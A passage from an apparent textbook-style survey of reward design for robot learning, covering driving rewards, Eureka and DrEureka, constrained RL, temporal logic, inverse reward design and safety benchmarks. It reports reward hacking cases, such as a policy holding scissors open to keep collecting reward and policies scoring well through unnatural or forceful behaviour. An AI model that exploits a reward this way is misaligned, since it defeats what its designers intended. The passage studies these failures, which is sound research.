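The guarantee can easily fail at the end of an attempt. If a timer stops the attempt after ten steps and the program leaves Φ at 0.5, holding the drawer half open gives a return of 0.9¹⁰ × 0.5, or 0.17. The guarantee also applies only to the true reward as written, so it doesn't make up for anything that reward leaves out.

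### Rewards for autonomous driving

Potential-based shaping requires the designer to write the true reward and the shaping bonus separately. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) found that researchers rarely did this. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. At least 13 of the 19 used shaping. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, and one penalized changing lanes, which also discourages moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Of the eight shaping papers studied in detail, none separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it preserved the best policy.

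Knox and colleagues then imagined two cases, one in which the car drives normally until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. They could calculate the returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return. This can happen when the reward for driving halfway exceeds the penalty for a collision.

The remaining two looked acceptable until Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk they allowed. If p is the probability of arriving safely, driving and staying parked are equally good when

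G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the return. Suppose staying parked returns 0, a safe 10 km drive returns 10 and a crash returns −90. The two sides are equal at p = 0.9. A policy that crashes on slightly fewer than one drive in ten would then score better than leaving the car at home. On these numbers, a designer who wanted a million kilometres between crashes would need a crash to return about −1,000,000.

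None of the nine reward functions required the car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest allowed a crash rate about 2,000 times Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for such a driver. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

Knox and colleagues accept that a heavy crash penalty may teach an unskilled policy to stay parked, so that it never learns to drive. They suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. In either case, the final reward reflects a deliberately chosen tolerance for risk.

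These tests belong to a list of eight checks. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault in the reward, while failing one of the others is a warning. Applied to the middle drawer, the checks might look like this:

| Check | Question about the drawer reward |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the robot earn reward for a method, such as approaching the handle? |
| Preference order | Does opening only the middle drawer score higher than opening both? |
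| Risk tolerance | How likely must the handle be to break before staying still scores better? |
| Loopholes | Can the robot earn more by opening and shutting the drawer repeatedly? |
| Missing attributes | Does the formula leave out the upper drawer? |
| Redundant attributes | Do two terms penalize the same damage? |
| Trial and error | Did the designer change the reward to help one algorithm learn? |
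| Incomplete description | Does the write-up omit the discount, the time step or when an attempt ends? |

A person has to work through these questions by hand. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive way to validate driving rewards, and calls manual checking impractical in such a complex domain. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for part of this checking, which measures how well a reward function's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's. The metric can mislead if the person's stated preferences don't match what they want.

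### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Researchers on eight of the driving papers told Knox and colleagues that they had designed their rewards by writing a weighted sum, training a policy, looking at the result and adjusting the terms or weights until they were satisfied. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues tested how this process affects the reward.

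The study used a small simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by the true score the agents accumulated during training. They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm, either the discount or the learning rate, and ranked the functions again. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12 across these comparisons. With one reward function, the total score was roughly 5,000 to 20,000 at a discount of 0.99 and 87,000 to 102,000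 at a discount of 0.8.

Booth and colleagues ranked 107 reward functions that people had written under each of four learning algorithms, and comparing the rankings gave values of τ from −0.08 to 0.25. A reward tuned with one algorithm may therefore be a poor choice for another. They call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely. They ranked the rewards by the score over the whole of training, so a reward can rank low because learning with it is slow, even if the best policy under it is correct.

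They also watched 30 people design rewards for the same world in one-hour sessions. The participants ranged from advanced undergraduates to a postdoctoral researcher, and all had studied or used reinforcement learning. They could choose the algorithm, its settings and the reward, and the best ten would earn a bonus.

More than half of participants (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one arrangement of the food and water, usually because they had ranked the four conditions from worst to best and assigned numbers to match, without working out how the numbers would add up over time. One participant gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for neither. The order looks sensible, but the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. That earns 0.3 at almost every step, whereas an agent that walks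 to the food may become thirsty on the way and then receive −1 per step until it gets back to the water.

Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier arrangements, 15 had overfitted, meaning that at least one of their earlier rewards did much better than their final choice with a standard version of at least one algorithm. Nearly everyone (97%) added shaping, although all the available algorithms could learn from the true score alone. In the standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers to reward what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. Booth and colleagues note that one of the book's examples breaks this rule by adding a bonus for exploration.

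The study covers only one very simple world. A real robot's reward has many more terms and weights, and a designer can't check them by computing the best policy.

### Eureka

Trial and error is slow for people, and much of it consists of editing short programs, which language models do well. Ma and colleagues automated it in 2023 with a system called Eureka. It searches for a reward whose trained policy gets the highest possible score on a separate measure of success. The reward itself doesn't have to resemble that measure. The loop works as follows:

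1. The system gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that lists what it can measure, with any existing reward removed.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions in Python.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy with each candidate that runs.
4. The success measure scores the policies, and the system keeps the reward that produced the best one.
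5. The system sends GPT-4 that reward, with a record of how the success score and each term changed during training. GPT-4 writes 16 revisions, and the loop returns to step 3.

The record helps GPT-4 choose which term to change. The prompt includes advice to rescale, rewrite or discard a term whose value barely changes, and to start again if the success rate stays near zero. When Ma and colleagues removed the individual terms' values from the record and left only the success score, average performance on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

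Ma and colleagues ran five rounds of this loop and repeated the whole search five times, so each task used up to 400 candidates. Each search took less than a day on eight graphics processors. Training just one policy on a physical arm took Luo and colleagues at least an hour in most cases, so a search of this size is practical only in simulation.

The resulting rewards matched or beat the human-written ones on 24 of 29 simulated tasks. They did so on all nine tasks in a set with varied robots and on 15 of the 20 in a set for two robot hands. The average improvement was 52%, on a scale where training on the success measure alone scores 0 and training on the human-written reward scores 1. Ma and colleagues capped each task's score at 3 so that a few very large gains wouldn't dominate the average.

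The benchmarks' developers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings for the human-written rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. But Eureka also had an advantage, because it chose among hundreds of candidates using the same measure that was later used to evaluate it. The human-written rewards were the ones supplied with the benchmarks, so the comparison doesn't show how well people would do with the same number of trials.

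People and language models seem to be good at different parts of writing a reward. Ma and colleagues started Eureka's search from a human-written reward, and on every task where they tried this, the result was better than both the original reward and that of an ordinary Eureka search, even when the human reward was poor. They suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less skilled at combining them. Participants in Booth and colleagues' study similarly knew that hunger and thirst mattered but chose numbers that added up badly.

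### The success measure

Eureka writes the reward automatically, but step 4 depends on a measure that a person has already written. For opening a cabinet, one of its 29 tasks, the measure is a single line of code that returns 1 when `cabinet_pos` exceeds 0.39 and 0 otherwise. Like the 54 mm rule, it doesn't measure the other drawers, so a reward that trains a policy to drag a neighbouring drawer open can still rank first.

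Wan and colleagues point out that ranking by the task's own measure at least checks the generated code against what the task requires. In two systems they describe, Code-as-Monitor and ReKep, a model writes rules for a robot without an equivalent check. Without such a check, a plausible reward term can do harm. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a generated reward function rewarded the robot for open scissors, and the policy held them slightly open to keep collecting the reward. The paper uses a causal graph to prune such terms.

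A person can also comment on the behaviour directly. Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic record with plain-language comments while developing a reward for a simulated humanoid runner. They then showed 20 people videos of this runner and of one trained with the best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the first runner, although it was somewhat slower and so would have scored lower on the success measure, which counted only speed.

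### DrEureka

A robot can score highly in simulation by behaving in ways that would damage a real one, such as driving its motors too hard. If the success measure leaves out effort, a search like Eureka's tends to favour rewards that don't penalise it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) extended Eureka in *DrEureka* to deal with this problem and with differences between simulated and real physics.

They first added safety instructions to the prompt, asking for reward terms that encourage stable and smooth movement. This lets the language model balance all the terms together. If a penalty is instead added to a finished reward and is too large, it can make the robot so cautious that it hardly moves.

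After producing a new reward, DrEureka uses a language model to choose how to vary the physics during training. Engineers often train a policy across many values of friction, mass and similar properties so that it can cope with the real ones, a technique called domain randomization. If the range is too wide, the task may be impossible at the extremes, and learning suffers. To set limits, DrEureka tests the policy trained with the new reward, changing one property at a time and leaving the others at their defaults. The lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds become the limits for that property. The language model then chooses which properties to vary and a range for each within those limits, and the system trains new policies.

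On a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, these policies walked 34% faster and 20% farther across various surfaces than policies trained with an existing human-written reward and human-chosen ranges. A robot hand turned a cube nearly 300% more in a fixed time than with the human design, though that was the best of several DrEureka policies. The system also trained the four-legged robot to balance and walk on a yoga ball, a task with no earlier human design. The robot stayed on the ball for minutes at a time, indoors and outdoors.

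Ma and colleagues couldn't use simulation to pick the best of the final policies, because each had trained under different physics and their scores weren't comparable. They therefore measured how well every policy performed on the real robot. A person still had to supply a measure of success in simulation.

### Newer reward-writing systems

Many systems have since extended Eureka's loop with larger populations of candidates, search trees, longer memories or extra critics. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, compares six published methods under the same training budgets, all in simulation. REvolve, which evolves several separate groups of rewards, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. No other method was consistently better than the rest.

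The study also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the policy from the point in training when its own reward peaked
- summarizing the feedback for the language model
- showing the language model the last four rounds of its work
- ranking candidates by whether the task succeeded

Extra rounds brought smaller and smaller gains, probably because most generated rewards are weighted sums and the later revisions mainly adjust the weights.

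Some newer methods search without a success measure. One of them, RDA, shows frames from each rollout to a vision-language model, which rates how fully the robot completed the task. The researchers built an improved version of RDA called ERA-U, and another called ERA-S, which differs from ERA-U only in that it ranks candidates by the benchmark's human-written reward. Across 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second, so a model's rating can work well as a substitute for a success measure. The researchers had used benchmark scores on four of the tasks to choose ERA-U's design, but ERA-U still ranked second when they left those tasks out.

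Visual judgment is most useful when the request is about how a robot should move. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to use particular gaits, such as a trot or a sideways crawl. A robot that is supposed to trot can earn a high reward for forward speed while dragging its hind legs. In their system, a video-language model describes what is wrong with each trained policy, and a group of language models uses earlier attempts to decide which reward to revise and how.

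The results depend on the gait and on how the behaviour is judged. In scores computed from the simulator's state, a four-legged robot achieved 70.5% on a canter with ROOT and 0.8% with Eureka. On a sideways crawl, it achieved 47.7% with ROOT and 65.2% with Text2Reward, an earlier method. A video-language model also rated how well the behaviour matched the request, giving ROOT an average of 4.14 out of 5 and the best earlier method 3.56, but such a rating may favour a system that revises its rewards using a similar model's comments. Human judges preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of paired comparisons, a much smaller advantage.

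Human-written measures can also disagree with people's judgment of how well a robot did a task. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched rollouts and rated how fully the robot had completed the task. Their ratings had a correlation with the benchmark scores of 0.78 on tabletop tasks such as pressing a button, 0.36 on tasks that involve caring for a person, and 0.26 on tasks for a humanoid robot. These figures are rough because there were only two raters, but individual cases show the same problem. Nine humanoid policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple programs by hand that made the robot hop backward or rock in place, and these earned about as much.

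In a task of scratching a patient's itch, one policy scored well even though it once pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms. Force is hard to see in a video, so a vision-language model acting as a judge could easily miss it too. The researchers recommend giving such a judge the measurements that the task depends on. Their own judge had also been scoring clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, which they noticed only when people watched the clips.

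## Stating what a reward formula leaves out

A designer can add a penalty for force to the reward for scratching a patient's itch, but the robot will still press too hard whenever the added reward exceeds the penalty. A real patient would need a limit on the force. Weighted sums like this one also deal poorly with rules about order and timing, situations the designer never imagined, and side effects on things nobody thought to mention. Researchers have proposed a remedy for each of these omissions, each with its own assumptions.

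### Limits on cost

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the cost separate from the reward. The designer writes a reward R for the task, a cost C for whatever should stay rare, and a limit d. The training algorithm then looks for the policy π that solves

```
maximize J_R(π)   subject to   J_C(π) ≤ d
```

where J_R is the policy's average return and J_C is its average total cost. For the drawer, the reward could be 1 for opening the middle drawer and the cost could be 1 for knocking the upper one. A limit of 0.05 then allows a knock in at most 5% of attempts.

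Suppose the robot can learn three ways of pulling:

| Policy | Opens the middle drawer | Knocks the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 95% | 20% |
| Careful | 80% | 5% |
| Timid | 50% | 1% |

The careful policy is best under the 5% limit. If the reward instead uses a penalty weight w, each policy's score is its success rate minus w times its knock rate. The fast policy scores highest when w is below 1, the careful one when w is between 1 and 7.5, and the timid one when w is above 7.5.

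On a cabinet with stiffer drawers, the careful policy might succeed only 65% of the time while the other figures stay the same. At a weight of 1.5, the fast policy would then score 0.65 and the careful one 0.575, so the robot would use the fast policy and again knock the upper drawer in a fifth of its attempts. The 5% limit would still select the careful policy. Many constrained algorithms also use a weight internally, but they adjust it during training, raising it while the constrained quantity is above the limit and lowering it when the quantity is below.

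This method assumes that someone can name the unwanted effect in advance, measure it and choose a sensible limit. A detector that misses half the knocks would let the robot knock the drawer twice as often as intended. The limit also applies to an average, so it permits one knock in 20 attempts. The robot may exceed the limit while learning.

If even one violation is unacceptable, engineers can add a safety filter, a program that checks each of the policy's actions and overrides the unsafe ones. Wan and colleagues describe one that allows an arm to move only if it could still stop before a nearby person came within its reach. In simulation, the filter also improved the learned policy, because collisions no longer cut practice short. Such filters need an accurate model of how the robot moves and how fast a person can approach. They also tend to be conservative and may reject safe motions.

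### Order and timing

Sometimes no penalty weight works at all. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, give an example that we can adapt to the drawer. Suppose the person wants the middle drawer open and no contact with the upper one. The robot has two options:

- It can brush the upper drawer for one step and then open the middle one every time.
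- It can reach around the upper drawer, which usually works, but with probability p the gripper jams against the upper drawer and stays there.

Reaching around is better for any p below 1, because brushing always involves contact. Let the reward be 1 for opening the middle drawer on the second step, with a penalty of r for every step in contact and a discount of 0.8. One step of contact costs 0.8r, and a permanent jam costs (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …)r, which is 4r. The average returns are

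```
brush past:     0.64 − 0.8r
reach around:   0.64(1 − p) − 4pr
```

When p is 0.1, reaching around scores higher for any r above 0.16. When p is 0.3, no positive r makes reaching around score higher, because the average contact penalty is then 1.2r for reaching around and 0.8r for brushing past. The person cares whether contact happens, but the penalty grows with how long it lasts.

Temporal logic can state the rule directly. It combines true-or-false facts about each moment with a few operators:

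- "Next A" means that A is true at the next step.
- "Always A" means that A is true at every step.
- "Eventually A" means that A becomes true at some step.
- "A until B" means that A stays true until B becomes true, and that B does become true.

The drawer task is then "no contact until the middle drawer is open", and the robot's objective is the probability of satisfying that formula. Brushing past scores 0 and reaching around scores 1 − p. To train on this objective, a program translates the formula into a small state machine that records whether contact has happened, and adds that record to the robot's state. The reward can then penalize only the first contact.

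A formula that is only true or false gives a sparse reward. Signal Temporal Logic, a version for measured quantities, also gives a satisfaction margin, which is positive when a rollout meets the rule and negative when it doesn't. Wan and colleagues use the example of a gripper that must close within 0.25 m of a table. The margin is 0.25 minus the gripper's distance from the table when it closes:

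| Distance when the gripper closes | Margin |
|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 0.20 |
| 0.10 m | 0.15 |
| 0.20 m | 0.05 |
| 0.30 m | −0.05 |

To score a longer formula, a program takes the smallest margin over time for "always", the largest for "eventually", and the smaller of the two margins for "and". Suppose the middle drawer must eventually open at least 54 mm and the upper drawer must always stay within 20 mm of its starting position. If the middle drawer opens 60 mm and the upper one moves 35 mm, the two margins are 6 and −15, so the rollout scores −15. Opening the middle drawer further doesn't raise the score, whereas in a weighted sum it could make up for moving the upper one.

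Using the margin as a dense reward adds a preference that the rule doesn't contain. The rule treats 0.05 m and 0.20 m as equally acceptable, but a policy trained on the margin learns to close the gripper as near the table as it can, which might scrape the table. The designer could also require the gripper to stay at least 0.02 m above the table, so that the margin peaks at 0.135 m, but would have to foresee the scraping to do so. The program also needs to know the distances, so Wan and colleagues find the margin used as a reward where a simulator supplies exact states.

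Some formulas are impossible to learn reliably. Littman and colleagues consider "always stay in the good state" in a task that never ends. A policy that never leaves the good state satisfies this formula with probability 1, and one that leaves it once in 10,000 steps satisfies it with probability 0, yet no fixed number of trials is enough to distinguish the two reliably. They therefore let each operator expire at random. If "always" has a one-in-ten chance of expiring after each step, the second policy satisfies the formula with probability 0.999, so a small error in estimating a policy's behaviour causes only a small error in that probability.

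### Tasks with no equivalent reward

In the jammed gripper example, the reward worked once the state included a record of past contact. Without such a record, some tasks have no suitable reward. Suppose a two-handed robot handles raw chicken and then makes a salad. Either hand can do either job, but the same hand must not do both. The state shows which job the robot is doing but not which hand it used before.

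Let c_L and c_R be the rewards for handling the chicken with the left and right hand, and s_L and s_R the rewards for making the salad. The four policies earn:

| Policy | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then right | c_L + s_R | Yes |
| Right, then left | c_R + s_L | Yes |
| Left both times | c_L + s_L | No |
| Right both times | c_R + s_R | No |

The two acceptable totals add up to c_L + c_R + s_L + s_R, and so do the two unacceptable ones. So no numbers the designer picks can make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones.

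The example has the same structure as one in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also discusses. Abel and colleagues define a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of rollouts. For each definition, they prove that some tasks have no equivalent reward that depends only on the current state and action. They also give efficient algorithms that, for a small enough environment, either find a suitable reward or show that none exists.

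Using several rewards avoids the problem. In the kitchen, one reward could count uses of the left hand and another could count uses of the right, and the task could require each total to be at least 1. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) proves that a set of rewards can pick out any group of deterministic policies, except in degenerate cases.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, reach a similar conclusion about constraints. They point out that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the present state, some reward makes that policy optimal. But robot training rarely finds the optimal policy, so they ask whether a reward ranks all policies correctly. By that standard, a single reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum.

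A cost limit ranks the policies that meet it by return alone and those that exceed it by cost alone. No fixed weight can produce this ranking, except in degenerate cases such as when every policy meets the limit. Skalse and Abate prove similar results for risk aversion, such as preferring a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, and for instructions about what the robot could do, such as "always be able to return to the start".

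These theorems show that the designer can't count on a weight to express the limit across all the policies that training might produce. They don't show that a weighted sum will lead to bad behaviour in a given case, and a weight of 1.5 did select the careful policy on the first cabinet.

### Situations the designer never imagined

Limits and temporal rules help only with problems that someone has thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to drive to a target. She expects dirt paths and lawns, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward doesn't mention, and drives through it.

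They propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants. She chose it because it worked in the environments she had in mind, so it provides little evidence about anything those environments lacked.

Each rollout has a list of features φ, such as how many cells of grass and lava it crosses, and its reward is the weighted sum w·φ. Let w* be the weights that express what Alice truly wants, w̃ the weights she wrote, and M̃ the training environment. The probability that she writes w̃ is

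P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃),

where φ̃ is the average feature list of the rollouts that the robot produces in M̃ when it follows w̃. Alice is therefore more likely to write a proxy reward if it leads to behaviour that she would value in training. The number β describes her skill. At 0 she picks a proxy at random, and at high values she almost always picks the best one.

Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each possible w*, given what she wrote:

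P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w*) exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*).

P(w*) is the robot's belief before it sees the proxy. Z(w*) adds up exp(β w*·φ̃) over every proxy Alice could have written. Dividing by Z(w*) keeps the robot from favouring weights that would give every proxy a high score.

Suppose Alice has only two proxies to choose from, one that penalizes grass and one that ignores it. On the training map, the first leads the robot around a lawn and the second leads it across five cells of grass. If β is 1 and her true weight on grass is −1, she chooses the first proxy with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 0.993. If her true weight is 0, she has no reason to prefer either, and the probability is 0.5. A robot that starts with equal probability on the two weights will assign a probability of 0.67 to −1 after it sees the first proxy.

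The training map contains no lava, so the robot crosses no lava cells under either proxy. The likelihood is then the same whether Alice's true weight on lava is −10, 0 or 10, and the robot's belief about that weight doesn't change, even if her proxy explicitly gives lava a weight of 0.

The robot still has to decide what to do. Suppose reaching the target is worth 1, the direct route crosses one cell of lava, and a detour costs 0.4:

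| True weight on lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −9 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.6 |

If the three weights are equally likely, the direct route has the higher average, 1.0 against 0.6, so a robot that maximizes the average still drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

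"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In the harder tests, the robot had no lava sensor and received 50 raw numbers for each cell. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that followed the proxy reward literally. The problem was much harder for every method when the proxy relied on a terrain classifier, because the classifier could mistake a lava cell for the target.

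In another test, two sensors gave matching readings for every cell during training, but later one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The proxy used only one of the sensors. Because Alice could equally well have written a proxy that used the other, the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified as a target.

The last row of the table shows the drawback of this caution. If the unfamiliar cell had held a pot of gold worth 10, the robot would have taken the same detour and lost 10.4. A household robot constantly encounters objects that were absent from its training, and it would get little done if it avoided them all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot use its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer a question.

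The method also assumes that the robot knows which environment the designer had in mind, and that some weighted sum of its features comes close to what she wants. Calculating the probabilities requires working out how the robot would behave under many proxies, which is feasible on a small grid but difficult for a robot arm.

### Side effects

Some reward formulas leave out objects that were already in the robot's surroundings. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) imagine a robot waiter that gets a reward of 1 for each dish it serves. While rushing to serve dishes, it might knock over a cabinet of wine bottles. People forget to mention such objects because they are used to having them left alone.

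One response is to penalize the robot's impact, meaning any difference from what would have happened if it had done nothing. But this also penalizes effects that people want. A robot asked for coffee might buy a cup rather than make one, because making it would change the water level and the coffee machine.

Shah and Krasheninnikov observe that people have already arranged a room to suit themselves. If an intact vase stands where the owner walks every day, the owner has probably been avoiding it on purpose. Their algorithm accounts for what the owner might have done before the robot arrived, and searches for the reward that makes the present state of the room most likely.

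Suppose the owner has crossed the room 20 times. If they didn't care about the vase and had a 10% chance of breaking it on each crossing, it would have survived with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. If they did care, it would almost certainly have survived. A robot that initially considered these two possibilities equally likely should therefore raise its probability that the owner cares to 0.89 when it finds the vase intact. The robot learns much less from dust on the vase, because a vase gathers dust under almost any preferences.

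The method fails for a vase in a far corner. If a careless owner had only a 0.1% chance of breaking the vase on each crossing, it would still have survived with probability 0.98, so the robot's estimate that the owner is careful would rise only from 0.50 to 0.505. The partly open upper drawer is also ambiguous, because the owner may want it that way or may not have bothered to close it.

Shah and Krasheninnikov tested the algorithm only in small grid worlds, where the robot knew the exact consequences of every action. It needs this knowledge to reconstruct the past. The robot also has to combine the preferences it infers with the task it has been given. A messy room suggests that its owner doesn't mind the mess, even if the owner has just asked the robot to tidy up. Shah and Krasheninnikov add the two rewards using a weight, which brings back the problem of choosing a weight.

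### Task success and safety

Robots may also learn these unstated rules as they become more capable. Some benchmarks now test whether they do by scoring safety separately from task success.

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) argue that common-sense rules, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove, are too numerous to list. They introduced ASIMOV, a benchmark that tests whether vision-language models can judge if an instruction is undesirable in a given scene. The models' answers matched human judgments up to 84.3% of the time when their prompts included written rules that another model had generated.

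Models were better at recognizing dangers in written descriptions than at following safety rules when looking at images. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models written scenarios based on hospital injury reports, as part of the second version of the benchmark. The three leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. A separate test used 164 pairs of images and rules. For example, a model might be told that its robot can lift 10 kg per arm, then have to point to objects the robot could safely lift. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of responses broke the rule.

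Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google's latest planning model for robots is better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) introduces another version of ASIMOV, which tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions and asks for help when it is unsure.

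The first two versions of ASIMOV test a model's answers, whereas *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tests what robot policies do, by checking simulated rollouts against ten temporal-logic rules. One rule allows a robot to reach into a drawer only when the drawer is fully open. Another forbids a robot that has touched raw food from touching anything clean until it has sanitized its gripper. Huang and colleagues counted violations relative to the number of times a rule applied. Otherwise, a robot that never picked anything up would look safe because it could never drop anything.

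They ran seven policies on 40 tabletop tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, and five of them on 50 kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365, with 50 rollouts per task. On LIBERO, the policies that succeeded more often were also safer, with a correlation of −0.99 between success and violations. On the more complex kitchen tasks, the correlation was +0.66, but with only five policies this could easily be chance. The results show that a higher success rate doesn't guarantee safer behaviour, but not that more capable policies are more dangerous.

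Depending on the policy, 29% to 42% of the kitchen rollouts broke at least one rule, including some that succeeded at the task. Failed rollouts had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per occasion as successful ones. The exception was plating and serving food, where successful rollouts had about 0.10 violations per occasion, compared with 0.06 for all rollouts, so the robots often completed these tasks through unsafe contact. A reward for task success alone would reinforce that behaviour.

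Huang and colleagues also tried telling one policy to be safe. They ran it in unfamiliar kitchens with its usual instructions, with a short safety prompt, and with a long prompt that listed the rules:

| Instructions | Tasks completed | Rollouts with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 43.9% | 71.8% |
| Task and short safety prompt | 26.4% | 69.4% |
| Task and long safety prompt | 6.9% | 65.1% |

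The long prompt cut successes by 84% and rollouts with violations by only 9%. This policy had learned from demonstrations with ordinary task instructions, so the drop in successes may be due more to the unfamiliar prompts than to greater caution. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes a milder trade-off in IS-Bench, a test of household planning, where prompting models to reason about safety made their plans safer, but they completed fewer tasks.

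## Learning the reward from people, and mistaking what they care about

People can often show a robot what they want, or recognise it, more easily than they can write it down as a formula or rule. An algorithm can fit a reward function to their demonstrations or choices, but the fitted reward may track something that was only correlated with what they cared about.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

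Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. The simplest version assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally, and looks for rewards that would make the demonstrated policy the best one. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave early algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and found that a key difficulty is that many different rewards can make the same policy optimal.

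If R lists the reward of each state, the demonstrated policy π is optimal exactly when

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state under the demonstrator's policy. P_π contains the probabilities of each next state under the demonstrator's action, and P_a contains them under action a. The condition means that switching to a for one step never leads, on average, to a more valuable state. Many different R satisfy it, including a reward of zero in every state.

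Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate three reasons why a person's behaviour doesn't identify a single reward. First, a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits any demonstration. Second, multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same amount in every state, never changes which behaviour is best, so this ambiguity is harmless. Third, and most important for a robot, two rewards can both fit the demonstrated behaviour but lead to different behaviour in other situations.

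Suppose a person opens the middle drawer of a cabinet several times. They might want the middle drawer open, or the drawer 60 cm above the floor, or whichever drawer is below a partly open one. Repeating the demonstration won't show which, but demonstrating on a taller cabinet might. Amin and Singh proved that a learner that can freely choose the environments needs only a small number of them to remove the third kind of ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that when demonstrators act partly at random, demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant.

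Identifying a single reward is often unnecessary. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that if all the plausible rewards have the same best policies in the intended application, any of them is good enough. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the robot works somewhere the demonstrations didn't cover. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), researchers have commonly responded by adding assumptions until only one reward fits. The resulting reward is only as good as those assumptions.

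People also demonstrate imperfectly. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't mind the laptop getting wet or just wasn't attending to it. In their model, the probability of a demonstration τ is

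P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)),

where φᵢ is a feature such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how consistently they act on it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the demonstrations. Someone who cares a lot (θ = 10) but attends little (β = 0.1) therefore behaves just like someone who cares little (θ = 1) and attends fully (β = 1).

### Learning from comparisons

In preference learning, a person watches two rollouts and says which is better. This takes less skill than operating the robot, and the person doesn't have to invent a numerical score. The usual way to turn the choices into a reward is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of two rollouts, the probability that a person prefers B is

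```
P(B preferred) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))
               = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A))))
```

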